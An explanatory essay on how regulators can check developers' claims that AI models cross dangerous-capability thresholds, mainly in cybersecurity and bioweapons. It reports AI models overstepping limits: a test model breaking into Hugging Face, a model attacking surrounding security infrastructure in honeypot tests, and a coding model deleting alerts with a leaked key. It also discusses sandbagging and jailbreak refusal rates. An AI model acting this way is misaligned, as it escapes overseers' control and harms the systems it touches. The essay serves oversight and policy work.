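# How regulators should verify whether an AI model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

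## What a dangerous-capability threshold is, and who decides whether it is crossed

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, such as substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards or legal duties once an AI model reaches it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its own rules. It had never placed a model at that level before. The rating meant the company believed that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

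On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that OpenAI could not rule this out. The firmer label led to stricter measures. *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and would at first limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, by mistaking it for misuse. Despite the label, OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

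OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's document on how it tracks dangerous abilities, contains the rules behind the label. In it, OpenAI committed to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. By the time it announced the label, OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. These steps may well satisfy the commitment, but an outsider cannot tell from the announcement because OpenAI does not spell out the new training requirements in it.

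OpenAI made the decision itself, and no outside body had to agree. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra to the US government for review. But neither the government nor the company has to publish what such a review finds, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out.

### Compute, capability and risk

People who write rules for AI can set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or the harm it is likely to cause.

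Training compute is by far the easiest to measure. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training the model. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate it as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25. Above that figure, the law presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different uses) has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Developers of such models have extra duties. A developer can work out the total before training starts, and a regulator can compare it with records of chips and running time without querying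 the model.

Nobody can determine a model's abilities from that total, however. OpenAI says in its framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A developer can also distil a large model into a small one by training the small one on the large one's output. A model can also become more capable after the main training run, through further training on a narrow task or through a better harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI therefore retests when a distilled model shows an unexpected jump in ability, or when the company makes a significant change such as letting customers train a model further. The total also covers every subject at once, so it cannot distinguish a model that excels at breaking into computers from one that excels at translating poetry.

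The AI Act seems to allow for this. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Used this way, compute is a filter for selecting the models worth the expense of a closer look, and it will select some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

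A capability threshold describes the dangerous act itself. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two alternative conditions:

- With tools but no human help, the model can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), from the mildest to the most severe, against many well-defended critical systems in actual use.
- Told only the broad aim, the model can plan a new kind of cyberattack on well-defended targets and carry it through from start to finish.

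Both conditions concern the model working more or less alone. For biological and chemical weapons, the company's lower level, "High", instead depends on how much the model helps novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches it by giving them meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. The difference between what people achieve with the model and without it is called uplift. Measuring uplift directly requires a comparison group of people who work without the model, so it takes longer and costs more than testing whether a model can hack a browser. The fixed baseline matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's tools, successive models could each add a little help and together give novices a lot, without any one model crossing the threshold.

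A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity. OpenAI applies one when it decides whether to release a model. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives figures for severity, but its only standard for probability is the word "sufficiently". The public presumably cares about risk in the end, but a risk threshold is the hardest of the three to check because risk also depends on things outside the model. For example, if another developer releases a model of comparable danger without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it says so publicly, adds no meaningful risk and stays more protective than the other developer. The same model could then be acceptable with safeguards that would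 have been too weak a month earlier.

### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing. Testers choose tasks, give the model tools and time, and score the results. For the most serious dangers they have to use substitute tasks, since nobody can release a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work. In its biological tests, for example, OpenAI asks models about five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to fix failed laboratory procedures.

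Scores depend heavily on how hard testers try to get a model to show the most it can do, a process called elicitation. OpenAI aims to elicit as much as a capable adversary could. It uses the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best harness available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better technique.

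The company runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers, and for these tests it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has crossed the threshold. It can add "deep dives", in which experts probe the model by hand or outside laboratories run their own studies. Staff put the results into a report, and a group of senior employees weighs them with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. A score above the preset level does not settle the question, so the group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Two careful groups could presumably reach different conclusions from the same report.

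A model's ability to do something is separate from its propensity, or tendency, to do it. OpenAI tested both in Astra. To test propensity, it used "honeypots", which are tempting targets that a model should leave alone. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking than Sol.

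A capability threshold concerns only what a model can do, so the honeypot result is no reason to doubt the Critical label. A criminal who gets hold of the model supplies the bad intention himself. A model's propensity to misbehave matters for the other route to harm, in which the model takes an unauthorised step that no user asked for. Astra's result is reassuring about that risk, though OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions in a simulated environment.

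Risk depends on a model's capability and propensity, and also on the conditions around it, including who has access, which safeguards hold and how quickly anyone notices an attack. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusals lower the risk without reducing the capability, which is still available to anyone whose request is among the 8.5% not refused. That figure is a share of one company's test prompts, so a regulator could not convert it into a probability of harm without knowing how many attackers there are, how often they try and what they do next.

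### Who makes determinations today

For most dangerous abilities, the developer decides under its own framework. At OpenAI, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an arrangement that sounds looser for judging whether the company's protections are sufficient. Those judgments "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

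Other developers have comparable documents, and they borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped shape its criteria for which abilities to track, and that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered its framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building and had begun to rewrite it. Two weeks later, the company still applied the April 2025 conditions to Astra, almost word for word.

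In the European Union, the Commission, through its AI Office, decides which general-purpose models have systemic risk under the AI Act. When a model is classified this way because of its training compute, the decision determines the developer's duties but does not establish whether the model has any particular dangerous capability.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". President Trump assigned that task in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The benchmark is classified, and the order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence. Developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they cannot opt out of the NSA's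 assessment and may never learn its result. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the voluntary programme (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

A single model could therefore be rated Critical by its developer, carry systemic risk under European law, and have a status with the US government that nobody outside the government can discover. None of these labels implies the others. To a regulator, OpenAI's 1 September publication is a threshold claim, meaning a developer's statement that a model does or does not reach a capability threshold.

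### Missed crossings and false alarms

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold can miss a real crossing, which leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. They can also raise a false alarm, which imposes those safeguards, or a legal duty, on a model that does not warrant them. OpenAI addresses both errors when it says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of real crossings that a test catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

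Suppose a regulator examines 100 models, of which 10 have crossed the threshold, and its test flags 12 models, 8 of them correctly. The test misses two dangerous models, so its recall is 8/10, or 80%. It also wrongly flags four harmless models, whose developers have a justified complaint, so its precision is 8/12, or about 67%. If the regulator lowers the score that counts as a crossing, it will tend to miss fewer dangerous models but wrongly flag more harmless ones. It needs a better test to reduce both kinds of error.

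A missed crossing can be harder to undo than a false alarm. OpenAI tracks only abilities whose harms would be immediate or irremediable, so by its own criteria a missed crossing may be impossible to put right. A false alarm is usually reversible, but it can bring weeks of delay and extra monitoring. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of computing power. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can even reduce safety, because the people who would have used the model to find and repair flaws get it late or get a version that keeps blocking them.

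A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, through delay and lost sales, while a missed crossing mostly hurts other people. This is the plainest reason to check what a developer says. The developer also writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the scores. Regulators have some reason to check a claimed crossing too, since a firm that announces a model too powerful for ordinary release is also advertising it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions where AI's outputs carry high stakes.

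These decisions can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test. OpenAI's token-by-token monitoring was not running on that model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

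## Separating the legal, factual and predictive parts of a threshold claim

A developer who says "this model does not cross the threshold" is answering five questions at once. A regulator has to separate them, because each needs different evidence and usually a different kind of expert.

| Question | Kind of question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| What do the threshold's words mean? | Legal | The text, its definitions and purpose, the developer's earlier statements, how specialists use the terms |
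| What happened in the tests? | Past-conduct finding | Logs and scores, the version tested, the tools and time allowed, records of failed runs |
| What ability do those results show? | Scientific inference about the present | How closely the test tasks match the threshold, human comparison scores, results with better elicitation |
| What would people do with the model later? | Forecast | Who can get access, what attackers want and can afford, attempted misuse of earlier models |
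| Is the resulting risk acceptable? | Value judgement | Stated limits on risk, the expected harms and benefits, and who bears them |

If a threshold describes only an ability, a regulator can apply it by answering the questions about meaning, tests and ability. Some thresholds also depend on the harm that is expected to follow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind. A model crosses one of Google DeepMind's thresholds for biological and other weapons when its help to people with low or medium resources leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". This is partly a risk threshold, so applying it requires predicting how many people will try to cause such harm and how far they will get.

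Developers also have to choose how much harm to tolerate, and no experiment could show which level is right. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, while the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Even after the threshold's meaning and the model's ability are settled, someone has to decide whether that ability meets the threshold. Lawyers call this a mixed question because it asks whether established facts satisfy a legal description. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the model appeared to meet OpenAI's Critical criteria for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The break-in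 was an established fact, but it was still unclear whether an attack on one company counted as a novel strategy against "hardened targets", or showed that the model could exploit "many hardened real-world critical systems".

### Why "can" is neither a past event nor a forecast

A capability is what philosophers call a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, "this model can break into a well-defended network" may be true on the day training ends, even if nobody has yet asked the model to try and the developer deletes it overnight.

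A capability claim concerns what a model can do, including in runs that nobody has carried out. It differs from a finding about past conduct because logs record only particular runs. It also doesn't predict whether anyone will use the ability. A regulator who waited for a real attack would act too late, and a developer who replied that no criminal was likely to try would not be addressing whether the model has the ability.

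The evidence does come from past runs, though, and it takes judgement to get from a run to an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model that the company released in February 2026, contains a good example. In two simulated break-ins, the model reached its goal through a logging service that exposed secrets by mistake. In one of them it had set off too many alarms, so it used a key from a log to enter the alarm system and delete the alerts. OpenAI closed the gap in both simulations and ran them again. The model then solved one in the intended way and failed the other. Both original runs had ended in success, but only one went with the ability that the testers wanted to measure. (Finding the testers' mistake is arguably a hacking skill too. OpenAI called it realistic tradecraft.)

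A claim that a model "can" do something is also incomplete until someone states the conditions, since a model may do with a month of computing what it cannot do in an hour. When new results come in, how a regulator should treat an old determination depends on what changed. If someone finds a better prompt in August, the model probably already had the ability in June, so a June determination that it did not was probably wrong. If someone trains the model further in August, the June determination may have been right when it was made but is now out of date.

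### Claude Mythos 5: replacing experts or speeding them up

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. It also concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

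Both conclusions can be true because of how Anthropic words the threshold. A model reaches CB-2 when it could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to "novel development of chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm". Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without having to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

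Much of the reasoning behind a threshold claim rests on factual evidence. Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence that a model had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise about crop disease. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

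That result is striking, but the exercise was very small. Every pair had the model, so the exercise cannot show how far apart specialists and non-specialists would have been without it. There is also substantial contrary evidence. In a separate trial, five three-person teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Across the exercises, the model reliably recombined and extended published work but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

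A regulator could check those findings against transcripts and graders' notes, but could not use them to determine what "novel" means. If it refers to the weapon, a new combination of published techniques might be enough, and Mythos 5 is good at combining them. If it refers to the idea behind the weapon, the model's weak results on original thinking are strong evidence that it does not cross the threshold. Anthropic seems closer to the second reading, since it treats weak ideation as one of the two limitations that most clearly keep the model below the threshold.

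The meaning of "functionally substitute" matters at least as much. Anthropic found that the model does not replace "most forms" of world-class expertise, but that it may now do so in a few areas. Anthropic's explanation of the threshold concerns a team that would otherwise need one leading specialist. The model could have crossed the threshold if replacing that specialist in one area is enough, but it plainly falls short if it has to replace most kinds of expert.

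The wording of a threshold can affect how much a finding counts towards a crossing. In an older Anthropic policy that METR quotes, the highest weapons threshold covered substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes, with "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one example. Under that wording, a finding that the model accelerates expert teams would have been strong evidence that it had crossed the threshold.

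Anthropic also gave weight to how people would use the model in practice. It noted that getting a model's best scientific work still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts, and it doubted that ordinary users would match the test results. That doubt is sensible, but CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could presumably hire people with those skills, so a regulator should give it less weight than it would for a threshold about novices.

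The system card separates the forecast from the value judgement. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it, but did not believe such attackers were prioritising this. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any of its earlier models. Anthropic also added protection without waiting for a threshold to be crossed. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

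The same issue came up again in September, when Anthropic found "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted how much the public evidence depends on exercises with human participants. More exercises would help show what a model can do, but a regulator could not use them to determine how many specialists a model has to replace to reach the threshold.

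### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute about one table

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The complaint had legal weight because SB 53, a California law that took effect in January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

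OpenAI had decided to treat the model as High for cybersecurity. Its framework lists the risks for that level in one column and the safeguards in another. In the safeguards column, OpenAI calls for High-standard protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment". That column contains no other condition. In the risk column, however, OpenAI describes a model that gets round the company's own controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", roughly the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

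The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column. OpenAI relied on the risk column and argued that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguards column where it wanted them, such as the one about internal deployment, and it could have added one about autonomy there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, gave the same reading long before the dispute, though its summary included the word "probably". Calvin said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, that the commentators Zvi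 Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed.

OpenAI's reading does have some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only risk beside it that calls for protection against a misaligned model is the one involving autonomy. Another table in the framework has an entry for long-range autonomy, under which OpenAI would require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. This could cover every High model, or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

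If the Midas Project is right about the text, measuring the model's abilities hardly matters, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High and acknowledged that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI could still argue that treating a model as High is different from finding that it is High, since it had said that it was acting as a precaution and could not be certain the model had these abilities. But that defence would be awkward, because OpenAI had also said that it was activating the associated safeguards.

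If OpenAI is right about the text, the outcome depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the evidence on that was limited. OpenAI said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. It also admitted that it had no robust test or cut-off for it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help, so the company could not prove that the ability was absent.

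The system card has evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the cyber simulations suggested improved long-horizon autonomy. But the model solved none of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, an outside firm's test of whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations.

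A regulator should therefore decide how to read the text first, since one possible reading would make the harder scientific inquiry unnecessary. Nobody has publicly done so. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it was legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) go further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, arguing that OpenAI's text does not commit the company to any particular mitigation.

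### Can anyone really separate law from fact?

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, argued in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2003) that questions of law and questions of fact are not essentially different. On their view, what a law means is a fact that depends on what a legislature enacted and how people use words. If they are right, the legal and factual questions in the table at the start of this section do not differ in kind.

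The legal and factual parts of a threshold claim can be hard to separate. To learn what "novel" means in CB-2, a regulator would probably ask biologists, just as it would ask them about a test result. Interpretation also affects test scores. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that refusals do not hide the model's capabilities. Another tester could count the same refusal as a failure. Each tester's score would depend partly on its view of what the test is for.

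But the distinction between law and fact can be useful even if the two don't differ in kind. Allen and Pardo themselves explain the labels "law" and "fact" by their practical function of settling who decides an issue. A regulator needs such a division of labour. Its lawyers can decide once what "novel" means and publish the answer for every developer, while its technical staff examine each new model. The division also affects how closely a court will review each part of the decision.

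A regulator can sort a disputed point by asking whether the answer would also apply to other models. The number of specialists that a model must replace under CB-2 should be the same for Mythos 5 and a competitor's model, so the regulator should treat it as a question about what the threshold means. Whether Mythos 5 replaced a specialist in the crop exercise is a question of fact about that model. Some points will stay mixed, and for those the regulator can at least record which interpretation it adopted and whether another would have changed the result. That record also makes it harder for a developer to present a contestable interpretation as a technical judgement.

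### Drafting thresholds that people can test

Vague wording is a particular problem when the developer interprets it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but vague wording makes it easier for a company under that pressure to reach the conclusion that suits it.

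The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk tiers that are "measurable". The corresponding clause of SB 53 requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but does not include that word. A drafter can make a threshold measurable by specifying five things:

- **The actor.** OpenAI's definition of a "novice" is broad enough to include both a first-year student and an experienced laboratory technician. A tester would get different results from the two.
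- **The task.** OpenAI's High level for biology concerns creating a known threat, while Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers creating or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it. A model might help with one stage and be useless at the next.
- **The budget.** This includes time, money, computing power and tools. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions, and one of them sets a limit of this kind: the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, with no limit on cost.
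- **The comparison group.** In one of Anthropic's chemical trials, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 tools serves the same purpose.
- **The success rate.** OpenAI counted GPT-5.3-Codex as passing a simulated break-in if it succeeded once in 16 attempts, but in a test on web applications it measured how often single attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds once in 16 attempts would pass by the first rule and score about 6% by the second.

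A testable version of CB-2 might read as follows, though the figures are only illustrative. *A model crosses the threshold if at least one in five teams using it produces a design for an agreed harmless substitute task that independent graders rate as highly as the median design from specialist-led teams without the model. Each team using the model has three biologists, none of them a specialist in the field, and gets 30 days and up to $100,000 of computing power.* People would no longer need to argue about how much help counts as substitution, though they could still dispute whether the substitute task resembles a weapon closely enough.

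A numerical threshold does not prevent every dispute about wording. According to Gallagher, xAI, which develops the Grok models, undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The wording had apparently left room to argue about which models the limit covered.

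A precise threshold can also miss a danger that its drafters did not foresee. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. A regulator can keep some of that flexibility by combining a precise test with a broad description. A model that meets the test would count as having crossed the threshold, but a model that does not could still count if other evidence shows that it fits the description. This leaves some room for argument about wording, so the regulator should also require developers to ask for a ruling on any doubtful term before they release the model.

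## How a regulator gets the evidence: documents, model access and outside assessors

The company that built a model holds nearly all the evidence about it. A regulator can start with what the company publishes, then demand documents, query the model, examine it without its safeguards, and finally place an assessor inside the company. Each step takes more effort and money from both sides than the last and exposes some false claims that the earlier steps would not.

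Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, below the 40 it had set as the level for concern, and concludes that the model does not cross the threshold. This report could mislead if the developer left out a second run in which the model had better tools and solved 55 tasks, or if it tested an older version than the one it released. The model may also have refused tasks that it could have solved. Or it may have been sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability, either because the developer trained it to or without anyone intending it.

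### Published reports

Anyone can compare a published report with the developer's framework, with its earlier reports, and with what outsiders discover once the model is on sale. The comparison may show that the developer skipped a test it had promised or left out a safeguard. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on little more than this. But the comparison would not reveal the second run in the example. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

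California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure and is weaker on verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims. A large developer must publish its framework and, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of the part outside evaluators played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives no official a right to query a model or open its test logs. The Attorney General could presumably demand such records when investigating a suspected breach.

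New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Officials there will mainly see documents, as in California.

Illinois appears to go further. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that American state laws reach the training process only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits. SB 53 does not require audits, so the commentary is presumably referring to Illinois's SB 315. An auditor who can open the company's records could find the second run in the example, which an auditor who asks only whether the company followed its own procedures could easily miss.

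### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance, including unpublished material. Each request must state its purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. A legal briefing on Mondaq puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

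The wording of a request affects what the developer discloses. If officials ask for "the results of the hacking test", the developer in the example might send only the score of 12. If they ask for every run, with the version, tools and time allowed, it has to disclose the score of 55 or lie in writing. Neither request helps if the developer never ran the test with better tools, and a company that would rather not know what its model can do can avoid running it.

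Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the power took effect. His firm represents developers, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the post.

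Accounts also differ on who had to answer what. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of "the most advanced" models. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

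Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Some later reports seem to have confused these with the questions about safety. In October, for example, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) described the Commission as reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 firms. The number that received safety questions is probably smaller. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, although cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names two in its headline.

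None of the questions Virkkunen described was directly about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received further questions on Article 55. Those questions may well have covered test results, since Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models.

Developers have to answer the letters, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, a developer "shall supply the information requested", with no exception for simple requests. Mondaq explains that separate rules for AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, don't require anyone to answer a simple request, though a false answer can bring a fine. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that didn't answer the first.

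The AI Office prefers to talk to developers before it sends any request. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", and Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Talks are quick, and an engineer may mention something that no official would have thought to ask about. But the fines mentioned in Article 91 apply to replies to a formal request, so a developer presumably risks less by giving a misleading answer in conversation. The Commission can fix this by asking for any important statement again in writing.

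Officials also need a way to learn which documents to request. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. An employee who knows about the second run could report it, and officials could then request the specific documents they need.

### Access to the model

A regulator can run tests itself instead of relying on the developer's results. The simplest way is through an API (application programming interface), the channel that customers' software uses to send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The regulator can use tasks that the developer has never seen to expose an invented score, or a good score that the model got by memorising published answers.

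In the example, though, the regulator might simply get 12 again. It would have confirmed that the developer reported its own test honestly, and would still not know how many tasks the model would solve if it stopped refusing. It could not be sure which version was answering, or whether a filter was blocking some of the answers before they arrived. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argued that access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure it runs on is particularly important for finding risks that API tests cannot detect. (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it can do.)

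The AI Act is vague about what kind of access a regulator can get. *Article 92* lets the European Commission request access to a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code would not help much in checking whether a model crosses a capability threshold, because the code that runs a model contains very little of what the model has learned.

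The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, fills the gap. The Commission may now request:

- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- any level of access that the company's own employees have.

The regulator can set a minimum speed so that a developer cannot make a large test impractically slow, and the developer must remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation. The regulation does not specifically mention a version of the model without safeguards, but if the developer's staff use one, employee-level access should include it.

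This kind of access would expose most of the remaining problems in the example. With the weights, an evaluator can train the model further so that it stops refusing, and can check whether the file is the version named in the developer's test log. An evaluator who can inspect the hosting system would find a hidden filter. Sandbagging is harder to detect, but an evaluator who can retrain the model has a better chance than one who can only send it prompts. Even the weights would not show what the company knows about other models it has not disclosed.

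The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging of how officials use the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the regulator's questions might train its next model on them, and the regulator would then have to write new ones.

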